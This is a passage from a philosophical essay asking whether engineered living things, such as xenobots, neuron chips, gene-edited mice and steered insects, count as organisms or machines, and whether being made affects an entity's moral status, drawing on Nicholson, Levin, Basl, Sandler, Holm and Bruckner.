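Guo and colleagues describe these waves as signs of conscious activity but concede that tests on isolated brains have limits. Similar rhythms can occur in people in a coma, so the recordings don't prove that anything was aware. If the brains could support consciousness, McMahan's view implies that whatever was conscious in each pig survived the removal of its body. Animalists would have to say either that the pig was dead or that it had become a brain.

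The question of survival is much easier to answer in another experiment. In *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)*, Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues (2023) separated the blood supply to the heads of two anaesthetised pigs from the rest of the circulation. A computer-controlled pump then supplied the heads with blood for five hours, and the electrical activity of both brains hardly changed. Each pig still had its body, and on either view it was still the same animal. This suggests that an isolated brain is difficult to classify more because it has lost the rest of the animal than because it depends on a pump.

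### Editing a fertilised egg

People disagree about whether a technician who changes a gene in a fertilised mouse egg has altered a mouse or caused a different one to exist. The dispute is partly about when a mouse begins to exist. Biologists and philosophers have the same disagreement about human embryos. *Pregnant Females as Historical Individuals* lists proposals that an embryo becomes a separate individual at fertilisation, at implantation in the womb, at gastrulation (when its cells form the basic layers of the body) or once its organs have formed.

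If a mouse exists from fertilisation, the technician has altered an existing animal, but if it begins at gastrulation, the technician has altered only the material from which a mouse will develop. Early embryos can split or combine, which is a reason to prefer a later date. When one embryo splits and produces two animals, it is hard to see how it could have been the same individual as both. When two embryos combine to produce a mouse with four parents, there is no obvious reason to identify the mouse with one embryo rather than the other.

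Even if a mouse begins at fertilisation, editing its genome may not replace it with another mouse, because an exact genome seems neither sufficient nor necessary for being a particular animal. Identical twins start with the same genome but are two animals, and an animal remains the same one as it ages even though mutations make its cells differ. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that people could not have come from a different egg and sperm. If something similar is true of mice, a small edit gives little reason to think that the mouse has become a different animal, since it still came from the same egg and sperm.

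Replacing the egg's whole nucleus is more like making a new animal than altering one, but no obvious number of edits turns alteration into replacement. If the technician edits the sperm before fertilisation, there is no mouse yet on any of these accounts. These answers partly determine whether an edit can harm an existing animal.

Many genetically modified animals inherited the change from modified ancestors rather than being edited as eggs. Laboratory mice, for example, are commonly bred from a modified founder. A mouse bred this way never existed without the added gene, so people altered its lineage, not the mouse itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which a species is an individual, spread out in space and time, with organisms as its parts. Someone who extends this view to laboratory strains could say that the strain survived the modification.

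The test of survival has a clear answer for the wired cockroach, which exists before and after the work, and for the CL1, which came into existence when people assembled it. There is no agreed answer for the gradually replaced brain, the working brain without a body or the edited egg. The descendant of a modified mouse is clearly a new organism, but it doesn't fit the usual label because nobody modified it, and it is not a machine.

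## A sharp line, a scale or a choice of viewpoint

None of the criteria so far gives a clear answer in every case, but they might still agree often enough to reveal a boundary. To check this, the table applies them to the same six things. It leaves out composition, which fails even on the standard examples. The gene-edited animal in the table is a mouse that a technician edited as a fertilised egg.

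| Case | Origin | Purposes of its own? | Maintains itself? | A whole organism? | Did an earlier individual survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons on a chip | Assembled | No | No | No | No |
| Muscle-driven robot (the Harvard ray) | Assembled | No | No | No | No |
| Xenobot | Made from frog embryo cells | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Steered insect | Hatched, then wired | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
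| Rat with a human graft | Born, then grafted | Yes | Yes | Yes, but disputed whether the graft is part of it | Yes |
| Gene-edited mouse | Born with a gene that people chose; disputed whether this makes it an artefact | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

The entries describe each thing as a whole, so the chip is marked "no" for self-maintenance even though each of its neurons maintains itself for a while. The purpose column covers only a thing's own purposes, because all six also serve someone else's.

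By every criterion, the chip and the ray are machines, and the insect and the grafted rat are organisms. But the criteria are not independent, so this agreement is less impressive than it looks. On Nicholson's account, a thing has purposes of its own because it maintains itself, so the columns for purpose and self-maintenance have to match. Wholeness, on the physiological account, also depends on whether the parts keep one another going. In effect, the criteria form two groups, one about how a thing is organised now (purpose, self-maintenance and wholeness) and one about its history (origin and survival).

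The xenobot and the edited mouse are hard to classify for different reasons. Everyone agrees that xenobots come from a laboratory and that no earlier animal survives in one, but people disagree about how far a xenobot maintains itself as a whole. The mouse eats, heals and breeds much as other mice do, but people disagree about its past. Longer observation of xenobots could show how much of themselves they rebuild, but observing the adult mouse would not show whether a mouse already existed when the technician edited the egg.

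### A difference in kind

One response is to keep a sharp line between organisms and machines and to treat the awkward cases separately. Nicholson gives the best argument for the line, which is that one feature of organisms explains many others. Because organisms produce their own parts, he thinks, they also differ from machines in these ways:

- A machine's parts exist before the machine does, and it cannot do its job until someone has put them together. An embryo is a whole from the start, and it has to stay alive while its parts develop.
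- A microbe can divide again and again and leave a working whole each time. It is hard to imagine a machine that could do this.
- A machine malfunctions when it fails to do what its maker or user expects. An organism has standards of its own, because it stops existing if it doesn't meet them.

*Vitalism as Pathos* attributes a similar idea to the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who held that machines break down but do not fall sick. A toaster that burns bread is faulty only because someone wanted toast, but a blocked gut is bad for a cockroach regardless of what anyone wants.

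If Nicholson is right that these differences have a common source, organisms are a real kind, not just a convenient grouping. Chemists similarly treat gold as a real kind because the number of protons in its atoms explains much of how it behaves.

Nicholson can also explain why biologists learn so much by treating living things as machines. A heart depends on the rest of the body for its upkeep and serves a purpose beyond itself, so a heart studied alone resembles a machine. The method works less well on an early embryo, which has few specialised parts to study separately. The method's success with hearts doesn't show that the whole animal is a machine.

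Nicholson does not propose a third category for mixed cases, although Coyne comes close when he says that synthetic organisms differ in kind from both machines and natural organisms. To be more than a list of leftovers, such a category would need a shared feature that explains something about its members. The chip and the ray have one, since their living parts maintain themselves but the whole device does not. This explains why someone has to keep supplying both with nutrients and why, unlike a torpedo, neither could be left in storage for a year.

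However, the living cells in a donor heart on its way to a hospital also depend on outside support, so the category seems to be living tissue outside a body, only some of which is in devices. The category also does little to settle the two hard cases. The edited mouse maintains itself as well as other mice do, and people would still disagree about whether a xenobot was an organism or belonged with the tissue. Adding the category creates a second dispute, over how much living tissue a device needs before it stops being an ordinary machine.

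### Several scales and the problem of the heap

Another response is that there is no single boundary because the criteria come in degrees. Self-maintenance plainly does. *Life, its origin, and its distribution* points out that even most domestic animals rely on people to survive and reproduce.

Levin and Joshua Bongard, a computer scientist who worked with him on xenobots, propose a more detailed version in *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021). It has two scales, one for how far a thing was designed rather than evolved and one for how much autonomy it has. They apply each scale separately to cells, individuals and groups. For example, an animal could have cells with predictable synthetic circuits, be evolved and intelligent as an individual, and belong to a swarm with both designed and evolved members.

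They also imagine a swarm of robots and organisms in which the organisms evolve, the robots copy themselves, and each member can rearrange its own living and artificial parts. They ask where anyone could draw a line between life and artifice in it. The question resembles the sorites, an ancient puzzle about how many grains someone can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap.

Suppose a laboratory replaces a cockroach's body in 1,000 tiny steps, using manufactured parts that cannot rebuild themselves, until only a motorised model is left. The puzzle then goes like this:

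1. After 0 replacements, the thing is an organism.
2. If it is an organism after *n* replacements, it is still one after *n* + 1, because one tiny part cannot make the difference.
3. Therefore it is an organism after 1,000 replacements.

The conclusion is false, since the result is a motorised model. The same reasoning works backwards. The model is not an organism, and putting back one tiny living part never makes it an organism, which would mean that the original cockroach was not an organism either. Something must be wrong with the second premise, but it is hard to say what.

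Philosophers have offered several explanations of what goes wrong in this argument. Timothy Williamson holds that there is an exact cut-off, perhaps at step 412, but that nobody can know where it is. Supervaluationists think that a vague word has many acceptable exact meanings, each with its own cut-off, and that a thing is definitely an organism only if it counts as one under all of them. Others think a statement can be partly true. If "this is an organism" loses a thousandth of its truth at each step, every instance of the second premise is 0.999 true, which is why it sounds convincing. But after 1,000 steps the losses add up to 1, and the statement is completely false.

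These theories differ only on the cases in the middle of the series. On all of them, the untouched cockroach is an organism and the model is not, so the border can be vague without putting the cases at either end in doubt.

Even if no clean line separates machines from living things, it doesn't follow that a cockroach and a clock differ only in how people choose to approach them. Levin moves too quickly on this point in his 2025 essay *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*. He asks whether a cyborg made half of human cells and half of engineered circuitry is a machine or alive, and when an embryo's chemistry becomes a purposeful mind. He may be right that nobody who looks for a clean line can answer such questions.

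Having several scales creates a further difficulty, which more precise measurement would not remove. Suppose we score how far people designed a thing (*d*) and how far it depends on outside upkeep (*u*), each from 0 to 1, and combine the scores into an overall measure of how machine-like it is:

*m* = *wd* + (1 − *w*)*u*,

where *w* is the weight we give to design. As an invented example, let a xenobot score 0.4 for design, since people chose its shape but not its cells' genes, and 0.7 for dependence. Let a heavily edited mouse score 0.6 and 0.1. If the weights are equal, the xenobot is more machine-like, at 0.55 against 0.35. If design gets nine-tenths of the weight, the mouse is ahead by 0.55 to 0.43. The order changes at *w* = 0.75, and no fact about xenobots or mice tells us which weight to use. Which of them is more of a machine therefore depends on why someone is asking.

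### Ways of dealing with a system

Bongard and Levin go further and make the classification depend on what someone is trying to do. In their 2021 paper, they first argue that familiar contrasts between organisms and machines are out of date. Evolutionary algorithms now produce designs for jet engines and robots, and some machines can print and assemble almost all of their own parts. They concede that one difference is real for now. An animal's cells, tissues and organs each correct for disturbances at their own level, and engineers seldom build machines that way.

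They then redefine a machine as any system that magnifies or automates an agent's ability to change the world. Design or evolution must have shaped it, and someone must be able to control it using principles that people can discover. They include domesticated plants and animals, so a guide dog is a machine, and everything in the table probably is too. Such a broad term can be useful to researchers, but it cannot separate the six cases. The same is true of "analog computer", which Delvigne, Fedorec and Garza apply to biological systems in general in their part of *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026). *Emergent Behavior in Animal-Inspired Robotics* criticises the related claim that living organisms are machines nobody has invented yet, and concludes that it is either false or "just empty".

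Levin's 2025 essay relies less on redefinition. It treats "machine" and similar words as proposals about which tools to use on a system. One can change a clock's behaviour by rearranging its parts, a thermostat's by resetting its target, a dog's by training it and a person's by giving them reasons. Treating a patient's body as mechanical works well for an orthopaedic surgeon but would work badly for a psychotherapist. On Levin's view, neither has discovered what the patient really is.

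Each proposal has to work in practice, so he doesn't mean that people may say whatever they like. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* (Bongard and Levin, 2023) gives the test for the word "computer". In a given context, a thing is a computer to the degree that treating it as one helps an observer predict and control it better than rival descriptions would.

This approach makes good sense of some experiments. The team that steered flying beetles made them turn by stimulating a flight muscle directly, but left them to keep their own balance. A mechanical approach worked for turning and was unnecessary for balance. Nobody has settled whether the neurons in the Doom demonstration learned or only relayed signals, but an experiment could show which description predicts their behaviour better. Levin also argues that fixed categories discourage such experiments. Researchers have found learning in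 small networks of interacting chemicals, which they would not have looked for if they had been certain that chemicals cannot learn.

But a description can be useful to an engineer without settling what a thing is. Paramedics carrying an unconscious man downstairs may need to think of him only as a 70-kilogram load, but he is still a person. Levin would agree that "load" leaves out a great deal, but he would still have to explain why training works on a dog and not on a clock. The obvious explanation is that a dog's nervous system changes with experience, which is true whether or not anyone trains the dog. Successful prediction and control are evidence of such facts, so they can't replace those facts.

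The 2021 paper also suggests measuring how "persuadable" a system is by comparing the effort someone puts in with the change in behaviour that results. Moving a 200-kilogram block of aluminium takes a hard push, while a robot of the same weight may need only a signal. But a mousetrap would also score highly, because a light touch sets it off, even though that isn't persuasion. A better measure would include how many different things a system can do in response to different messages.

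In *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, Chirimuuta (2022) replies to Bongard and Levin. She thinks machine comparisons help biologists because they present a living thing as if someone had planned it, which also makes them strictly false. In a computer, the components that process information are separate from those that only hold the device together, but in a brain it is not clear which are which. She adds that the comparison becomes less helpful as machines become more lifelike, because comparing a brain with an artificial network that nobody understands explains very little.

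Part of the dispute is about the word "machine". Esposito, in *Homo ex Machina*, argues that comparisons between organisms and machines have relied on two conceptions of a machine, only one of which is centred on human beings. Nicholson uses the word for a thing that serves its maker or user, and he accepts that a self-maintaining system built from scratch would be an organism. Levin largely agrees that the machines people have made so far are nothing like life. Nicholson and Levin could therefore agree about many actual cases.

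They still disagree about whether the difference is in the things themselves. Nicholson has the better argument, because a cockroach rebuilds its tissues whether or not anyone finds that description useful. But self-maintenance comes in degrees, and he gives no reason to expect a sharp cut-off. Treating the criteria as several scales with clear cases at the ends fits the table better than either a sharp line or a choice of viewpoint. Researchers can still use whatever comparison helps them.

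### What machine language can hide

Synthetic biologists call microbes "genetically engineered machines" and describe processes inside cells as "genetic circuits". These comparisons are useful but can mislead. Joachim Boldt, in *Machine metaphors and ethics in synthetic biology* (2018), identifies three assumptions behind such language: that an organism's parts explain its behaviour, that its designer has given it a fixed function, and that anyone who knows the parts well enough can predict what it will do.

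Evolution undermines the last two. Some researchers have proposed giving engineered microbes a "suicide gene", a circuit that makes a toxin when someone adds a certain chemical, to kill any that escape. In practice, mutations tend to disable the circuit. Microbes with a broken circuit survive the treatment and reproduce, so using the safeguard favours the microbes it fails to kill.

Someone who thinks of a microbe as a machine may also overlook what it could do in a pond. Bacteria exchange nutrients and signals with other species, whereas an engineer who wants a reliable machine limits the outside influences on it. The risk is harder to judge for a radically new organism because there is no natural relative to compare it with. Boldt suggests introducing such organisms in small steps, with enough time to study the effects of each version. He wants experts in ecology and evolution to help assess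 any release, but he doesn't want biologists to abandon the machine metaphor.

Boldt also worries about moral status. An animal that can suffer has needs and desires, and it acts because some possible futures attract or repel it. Boldt argues that we cannot account for this if we explain its behaviour only by the parts that reliably cause it, so applying the machine metaphor to whole animals makes talk of their moral status unintelligible. This conclusion seems too strong, because a neuroscientist can trace a rat's pain to particular neurons without implying that the rat is not in pain.

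More plausibly, people who hear the word "machine" will not think to ask about pain at all. In a 2023 dialogue, *Taming the Technological Dragon with Michael Levin*, one speaker notes that both "machine" and "organism" raise ethical questions for the public, and asks why anyone should prefer "machine" to "synthetic organism". Levin concedes in his 2025 essay that "machine" now conveys largely misleading assumptions.

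Levin says in *The Space Of Possible Minds* that words like "life", "machine" and "robot" describe relationships, which have strong implications for ethics. But if "machine" means something like "a thing I propose to rewire", nobody can justify rewiring a thing by calling it a machine. They would have to point to something about the thing itself, such as whether rewiring could hurt it.

The bioethicist Julian Koplin recommends starting with questions of that kind. His Monash Lens article discusses pig embryos that scientists in Guangzhou had altered to stop them growing their own kidneys. The scientists injected human stem cells into the embryos, which then developed in a sow for up to 28 days. Their kidneys were largely human, and a few human cells ended up elsewhere, including in the brain.

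Someone could classify such an animal as a pig or a human by its proportion of human cells or by where those cells are. Koplin asks which matters more, "brain or buttocks", and how anyone could tell. A good reason to choose the brain would presumably be that brain cells affect what the animal can feel or care about. But someone who knows what the animal can feel or care about can use that to decide how to treat it, without first classifying it. For example, Koplin says that if a chimera came to care about its life as much as a typical human does, people should be as hesitant to kill it as they would be to kill a human.

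Koplin's claim that the old categories no longer make sense also goes too far, because an ordinary pig is still clearly a pig. But his advice doesn't depend on that claim. A researcher can ask whether a procedure will hurt the edited mouse without deciding whether the mouse is an artefact or when it began to exist.

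## Whether being made changes moral status

Koplin advises asking about moral status directly, but this lets us ignore the line between organisms and machines only if being made does not affect that status. If a thing counted for less because someone had made it, we would need to know its history before deciding how to treat it, and people disagree about the history of cases such as the edited mouse.

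The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, denied that a being's material matters in itself. He thought it made no moral difference whether someone consists of silicon or biological tissue, so long as this doesn't affect functionality or consciousness, and he objected to favouring carbon-based beings on the same grounds as racism. Bostrom also held that a being's moral status does not depend on how it came into existence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, turned these claims into two principles:

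- Substrate non-discrimination: if two beings function alike and have the same conscious experiences, they have the same moral status even if they consist of different materials.
- Ontogeny non-discrimination: if two such beings differ only in how they came to exist, they also have the same moral status.

Together, the principles support the following argument:

1. If two beings differ in moral status, some relevant difference between them explains why.
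2. Between beings that function alike and have the same experiences, a difference in material is not relevant.
3. Between such beings, a difference in how they came to exist is not relevant either.
4. If someone made one of these beings and nobody made the other, they differ only in material, in origin or in both.
5. Therefore they have the same moral status.

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* begins its "No-Relevant-Difference Argument" with a premise like the first. Few people would deny this premise, because it doesn't specify which differences are relevant.

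The second premise is plausible in simple cases. Suppose a surgeon replaced a damaged nerve with a wire that did the same work and left the patient's experience unchanged. It would be strange to think that the patient now mattered less morally. The third premise has similar support. Someone who objects to human cloning can still think that a cloned child would have the same rights as any other child.

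Both principles apply only to beings that match in functioning and experience. They imply that the two bodies in the two-route example have the same moral status, but not that the neuron chip and the wired cockroach do, because those function very differently. "Functioning alike" is also vague. A motorised capsule might swim along the same paths as a xenobot but be unable to close a wound. Whether the two function alike depends on whether self-repair counts, a question that will matter a great deal to biocentrists.

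McKeown argues in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings* that debates about artificial beings give too little weight to their bodies, because a body affects what a being can do and therefore what it prefers and values. This is a good reason to consider material, but it is compatible with the second premise, because two beings no longer function alike if a difference in their bodies changes what they can do or care about.

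### Artificial life

According to *Analysis of the intrinsic value of life* (Zhang, Chen and Liao, 2025), Bernard Baertschi applies the same reasoning to living things and holds that an organism's moral status would be the same whether people created it with biotechnology or nature produced it.

Douglas, Powell and Savulescu (2013), in *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?*, also conclude that an organism's genealogy does not affect its moral status. They were responding to the debate after Venter's synthetic genome, in which many people assumed that creating artificial life was morally significant in itself. They distinguish between creating artificial life and deriving an organism from existing life, which is what most genetic engineers do.

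Douglas and his co-authors also consider the possibility that it may be unclear whether the parts of artificial organisms have functions. On some theories, a heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts to survive, and a part of an entirely new organism has no such history. Douglas and his co-authors reply that this uncertainty doesn't affect moral status. Their reply is convincing for an organism that can feel, since its pain would be just as bad whether or not its nerves had a function. It is more controversial for an organism that can't feel, because some biocentrists base its moral status on its functions.

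*Synthetic Biology and the Moral Significance of Artificial Life* (2016) objects that Douglas and his co-authors define both "artificial life" and "moral significance" too narrowly. For example, creating artificial life might be acceptable only under certain conditions. But those conditions need not concern the organism's moral status. A government could require a laboratory to contain a new bacterium because it might harm other species, even if the bacterium had no moral status.

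### Species, naturalness and relationships

Some people think that every human being has full moral status just by belonging to the human species. This view explains why a newborn baby, or a person with a severe cognitive disability, counts as much as anyone else. Biologists usually trace species by descent, so the view seems to conflict with the third premise.

Basl replies in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* that if someone enhanced a chimpanzee until its cognitive capacities equalled ours, even a firm defender of animal experiments would have to give it the protection humans get. The example suggests that a being doesn't have to be human to have full moral status, but it leaves open whether being human is enough.

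Suppose a laboratory assembled a baby from synthetic chemicals, and she matched an ordinary newborn in every cell. If being human requires human ancestors, she isn't human, and a defender of the species view would need another reason to give her the same rights as an ordinary newborn. Most people would probably say either that she is human or that her rights don't depend on her ancestry, and both answers imply that being made doesn't lower her moral status.

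The species view is also little help with the neuron chip, although its cells are human. University of Oxford's *Synthetic Biology* asks whether people could use a computer made of synthetic human nerve cells merely as an instrument, or would owe it some kind of respect. The cells' species can't settle this, because a skin graft is also made of human cells, and a surgeon who discards one doesn't wrong the graft.

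Another possible reason to treat made things differently is that they aren't natural. The philosopher Robert Elliot compared a restored landscape to a forged painting, which may look exactly like the original but lacks the history that people value. That history may be a good reason to protect an old forest rather than plant a new one. But a painting doesn't have interests just because people value its history, so the comparison doesn't show that natural things have a higher moral status than artificial ones.

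Zhang and colleagues, who adapt a theory of Ronald Sandler's, make a similar distinction. People may value something for its own sake because of its history or beauty, but only "inherent worth" creates obligations to the thing itself. They rank synthetic organisms from microbes through plants, invertebrates and vertebrates to humans, and deny inherent worth only to the microbes. Since people made all of these organisms, their rank depends on what kind of organism they are.

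Dogs also give us reason to doubt that moral status depends on naturalness. Breeders have changed dogs a great deal, so a dog is less natural than a wolf. If naturalness raised moral status, a dog's pain should count for less than an equal pain in a wolf, but kicking a dog is no less serious because breeders shaped it.

Those who ground moral status in relationships can reject the fourth premise, because two matching beings might have different relationships with people. Mark Coeckelbergh, for example, thinks a social robot may deserve indirect moral concern if someone has become attached to it or works alongside it. In *Is it time for robot rights?*, Müller (2021) criticises proposals to replace the usual conditions for moral status with this kind of approach as poorly motivated.

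Relationships create obligations. Parents owe their own child things they don't owe a stranger's child, but both children have the same moral status. If status depended on relationships, a stray dog that nobody cared about would count for less than a pet with the same capacity to suffer. A relational view also wouldn't put all made things on one side of the line, since people may be much fonder of a robot than of a cockroach.

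### Taylor and Varner on having a good of one's own

Biocentrists need to distinguish organisms from machines more than sentientists do. Someone who thinks that only sentient beings have moral status can exclude a car because it feels nothing. A biocentrist grants moral status to an oak, which probably feels nothing either, and so needs another reason to exclude the car.

Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, sets out the usual argument for ascribing interests to organisms. An organism is directed towards certain ends, such as surviving and reproducing, and its parts work towards them. Whatever helps the parts to work is good for the organism, and whatever hinders them is bad for it. Watering an oak is good for it, even if nobody cares about the tree, because its roots function by absorbing water.

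Paul Taylor gave an influential version of this argument in *Respect for Nature* (1986). He described an organism as "pursuing its own good in its own unique way", which it can do without knowing what is good for it or wanting anything.

Taylor contrasted organisms with a pile of sand, which has no good of its own. As Coyne quotes him, a person who claims to promote the sand's good by sheltering it from rain probably means that somebody needs dry sand. A car is a harder case because it has a purpose and parts that serve it. Taylor and other biocentrists answer that this purpose comes from the people who made or use the car. They thus use the earlier contrast between internal and external purposes to decide what has moral status.

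Moosavi reports that critics have asked what makes a purpose borrowed and why a borrowed purpose should prevent the car from having interests. Gary Varner gave a more definite answer in 1998, based on natural selection. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive, so only pumping is its function. On Varner's view, functions that come from natural selection give an organism interests. A car's functions come from its designers' intentions, so on his view it has no interests.

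Varner's account gives the expected answers for oaks and cars, but Moosavi notes that Varner never explains why only natural selection can give a thing a good of its own. Some simple crystals that form clay might also meet the conditions for natural selection, since they replicate and can vary, yet few people think crystals have interests.

Synthetic organisms are a more serious problem for Varner. Basl's *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology* discusses Arto, an imaginary organism that the philosopher Sune Holm introduced in 2012. People designed Arto only to sustain itself and reproduce. If its membrane fails, Arto dies, just as a bacterium would. But because natural selection didn't produce Arto, Varner's account implies that it has no interest in keeping its membrane intact, even though an identical organism that had evolved would have one.

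If Varner also treats having interests as necessary for moral status, he has to reject Bostrom and Yudkowsky's second principle. Arto and its evolved counterpart would function alike and, if neither feels anything, would not differ in experience, yet they would differ in moral status because of their origins. A biocentrist who finds this hard to accept needs an account that includes Arto and preferably excludes the car.

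### Basl and Sandler's argument

John Basl and Ronald Sandler argue that any account of this kind which includes synthetic organisms will include cars as well. They start with the idea behind Varner's account, that selection gives parts their purposes, but see no reason to restrict it to natural selection:

1. If a thing has its parts because of a process that selected them for their effects, it is directed towards goals.
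2. If a thing is directed towards goals, it has a good of its own. What helps it to reach the goals is good for it, and what hinders it is bad.
3. Natural selection preserved roots because they absorb water, so an oak has a good of its own.
4. Synthetic biologists choose an organism's parts for their effects, so a synthetic organism has a good of its own too.
5. Engineers choose a car's wheels for their effects, so a car also has a good of its own.

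Basl and Sandler accept the last step, though they admit it is counterintuitive. People already say that neglecting to change the oil is bad for a car. They suggest that if humans died out, rusting would still seem bad for the remaining cars.

They also consider several ways to keep the argument from applying to cars. One is to insist that only living things can have a good of their own, but this assumes what the biocentrist is trying to prove unless being alive involves something relevant that cars lack. Another is to require that a thing respond to its surroundings and protect itself. A computer does this to some extent when it speeds up its fan to prevent overheating or isolates a file that contains a virus.

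They also argue that getting its goals from someone else doesn't stop those goals from being the car's own. If parents use genes and upbringing to make their child want to be a musician, their intentions explain the child's ambition, but the ambition is still hers. This shows that a being can get a goal from someone else and still have it as its own, but not that a car has goals of its own. The child is already a person who can want things, while whether a car can have goals at all is what is in dispute.

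They have a better reply to the suggestion that things made for use can't have a good of their own. Breeders produced sheepdogs to do a job, but a broken leg is bad for the dog as well as the shepherd. Similarly, growers bred blueberry bushes for their fruit, but alkaline soil stunts the bushes as well as reducing the crop. Something can be useful to people and also have a good of its own, though neither case shows that a car has one.

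The first step implies that a flower that came into existence by pure chance would have no good of its own, even if it matched an evolved flower exactly. It would produce nectar and attract bees, but its parts would have no history of selection, so it would have no goals and therefore no good. Basl compares it to gears that someone throws over their shoulder and that happen to land in the form of a clock. He says the result would not be a clock, because telling the time would not be its purpose.

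Basl doesn't apply this reasoning to minds. A dog that formed by chance could still suffer, and torturing it would be bad for it. But the chance flower is a good reason to doubt the first step. Drought would kill it in the same way it would kill the evolved flower, and it seems arbitrary to say that drought is bad for only one of them.

### How Basl uses the result against biocentrism

Basl and Sandler do not conclude that people have obligations to cars. They think something can have a good of its own without that good mattering morally. Basl later used this gap against biocentrism. Dunnington, in *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, reviews Basl's 2019 book of the same name and explains the argument as a dilemma:

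- If selection does not give a thing a good of its own, biocentrists have no satisfactory explanation of how an oak can have one.
- If selection does give a thing a good of its own, corkscrews and computers have one too. They would then have moral status on the same basis as the oak, which almost nobody would accept.

Basl takes the second option but denies that having a good of one's own is enough for moral status. On his view, oaks and corkscrews both have a good of their own, but neither has moral status. So someone who saws through an oak harms it, but this harm gives no moral reason to stop.

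Dunnington describes several replies. A biocentrist could base moral status on something other than a good of one's own, or find a different reason to separate oaks from corkscrews. A religious biocentrist could say that only things God selected for a purpose have a good of their own. The most direct reply is to reject Basl's assumption that only a history of selection can give mindless things ends of their own. Coyne, Holm and Bruckner think that what organisms do for themselves matters more than that history.

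### Replies from what organisms do

Coyne thinks it is wrong to say that evolution designed organisms, because a designer intends a result and natural selection has no plan. He also argues that organisms help to shape themselves. The same genes can produce different bodies in different conditions, and an organism, unlike a chair, can change its surroundings in ways that affect its later development.

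The point about design barely weakens Basl and Sandler's argument, which requires only that roots exist because they helped earlier plants survive. That can be true without a plan. The point about development is stronger because it identifies something organisms do that chairs don't. It also makes selection less important, since a newly designed bacterium could adjust to its surroundings even without an evolutionary history.

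Coyne accepts this consequence. A synthetic organism exists because people wanted it, but once alive, it needs certain things to stay alive. He calls these its "proximate" interests and distinguishes them from the "ultimate" ones its designer sets. For Coyne, an organism with interests of its own has intrinsic value whether it is natural or designed. But he says this leaves open whether it is morally considerable, so his reply doesn't establish that synthetic organisms have moral status.

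*Teleology and biocentrism* (Holm 2017) explores an account based on how a system is organised. On this account, a part has a function because it contributes to a system that maintains itself. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping keeps the body alive, and the body in turn maintains the heart. A car's wheels help it move, but the car's movement doesn't repair or replace the wheels. Arto and the chance flower would both have a good of their own, because the account depends on what they do, not on where they came from.

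Basl objects that Holm's approach may include even more things than Basl's does. Holm acknowledges that candle flames and hurricanes might qualify, since each helps sustain itself. A flame melts the wax that feeds it, and a hurricane's winds draw in the warm, moist air that powers them. Requiring closure of constraints excludes the flame, which depends on a wick it didn't make. A hurricane is harder to exclude because its own circulation channels the air, although it has nothing like organs that rebuild one another.

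Moosavi thinks the accounts based on selection and on self-maintenance are both flawed because they try to reduce functions to facts about causes. She prefers a version of the argument that doesn't do this, though she acknowledges that its reach is more limited.

Bruckner (2025), in *Welfare Subjects and Autopoiesis*, defends a view similar to Holm's. He argues that every autopoietic thing is a "welfare subject", meaning a thing with a good of its own. He defines autopoiesis more loosely than Maturana and Varela do, counting anything that sustains, maintains and renews itself in ways that respond to its surroundings.

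Bruckner points out that people can have an interest in something without being interested in it. The balance of microbes in your gut affects how well you are doing even if you have never thought about it. He thinks plants have interests of this kind. A bean plant in a windy place grows a thicker stem than one in a calm place. A Venus flytrap closes only after something has tripped two triggers within 20 seconds, so it doesn't waste energy on false alarms. Bruckner argues that a plant makes certain things matter to it by responding to them and not to others. An engine without oil does nothing comparable to keep itself in existence.

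Bruckner presents this as the best explanation of which things have a good of their own, not as a proof. He starts with humans and deer, which clearly have one, and observes that both maintain themselves. But humans and deer can also feel, so they don't help us choose between his explanation and the view that feeling is what matters. Plants would help, since they maintain themselves and probably feel nothing, but people disagree about whether anything matters to a plant.

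He also accepts that a machine would have a good of its own if it maintained itself in the right way. This avoids favouring organisms simply because nobody made them. He considers the objection that people would then have reasons to promote the welfare of plants and machines, which may seem absurd.

### Xenobots and neurons on a chip

The table shows what each account seems to imply for a xenobot and for the neuron chip.

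| Account | Does a xenobot have a good of its own? | Does the neuron chip have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Varner | Probably not, because natural selection didn't produce xenobots | No, although natural selection did produce neurons |
| Basl and Sandler | Yes for the first kind, because people selected its shape for movement; less clear for the self-forming kind | Yes, because engineers chose its parts for their effects |
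| Coyne | Yes, if the whole cluster acts to keep itself going | Not as a device, though each cell might |
| Holm | Only so far as the whole cluster maintains itself | Not as a device, though each cell might |
| Bruckner | Perhaps, because it repairs damage, though it renews itself only to a limited extent | Not as a device, though each cell might |

Basl and Sandler's account gives strange results for both kinds of xenobot. The algorithm that shaped the first xenobots selected bodies that moved, so moving would be good for them. Nobody selected the shape of the self-forming kind, and its cilia did not evolve for swimming. Swimming might therefore be good for one xenobot but not for another that swims equally well.

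The account implies that it is good for the chip to do what its customers want, just as regular oil changes are good for a car. This has no bearing on whether playing Doom is good for the neurons. Neurons evolved because they helped animals survive, and the ones on the chip can no longer do that, but it would be odd to conclude from this alone that they are badly off.

On the accounts that rely on self-maintenance, the chip as a whole has no good of its own, but each of its neurons might. If so, the same is presumably true of every living cell in a person's skin. A scratch can kill many of those cells, yet nobody regards it as thousands of small wrongs. Self-maintenance alone therefore can't give each neuron much of a moral claim on anyone. A stronger claim would have to depend on what the neurons do together, especially if that included feeling something.

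The xenobot is harder to judge. Coyne, Holm and Bruckner could all agree that its artificial origin doesn't rule out moral status and still disagree about whether it maintains itself well enough to qualify. Experiments could narrow that disagreement, but they could not settle the dispute between biocentrists, who think self-maintenance matters morally even without feeling, and those who think only sentient beings count.

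### Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj's case for xenobots

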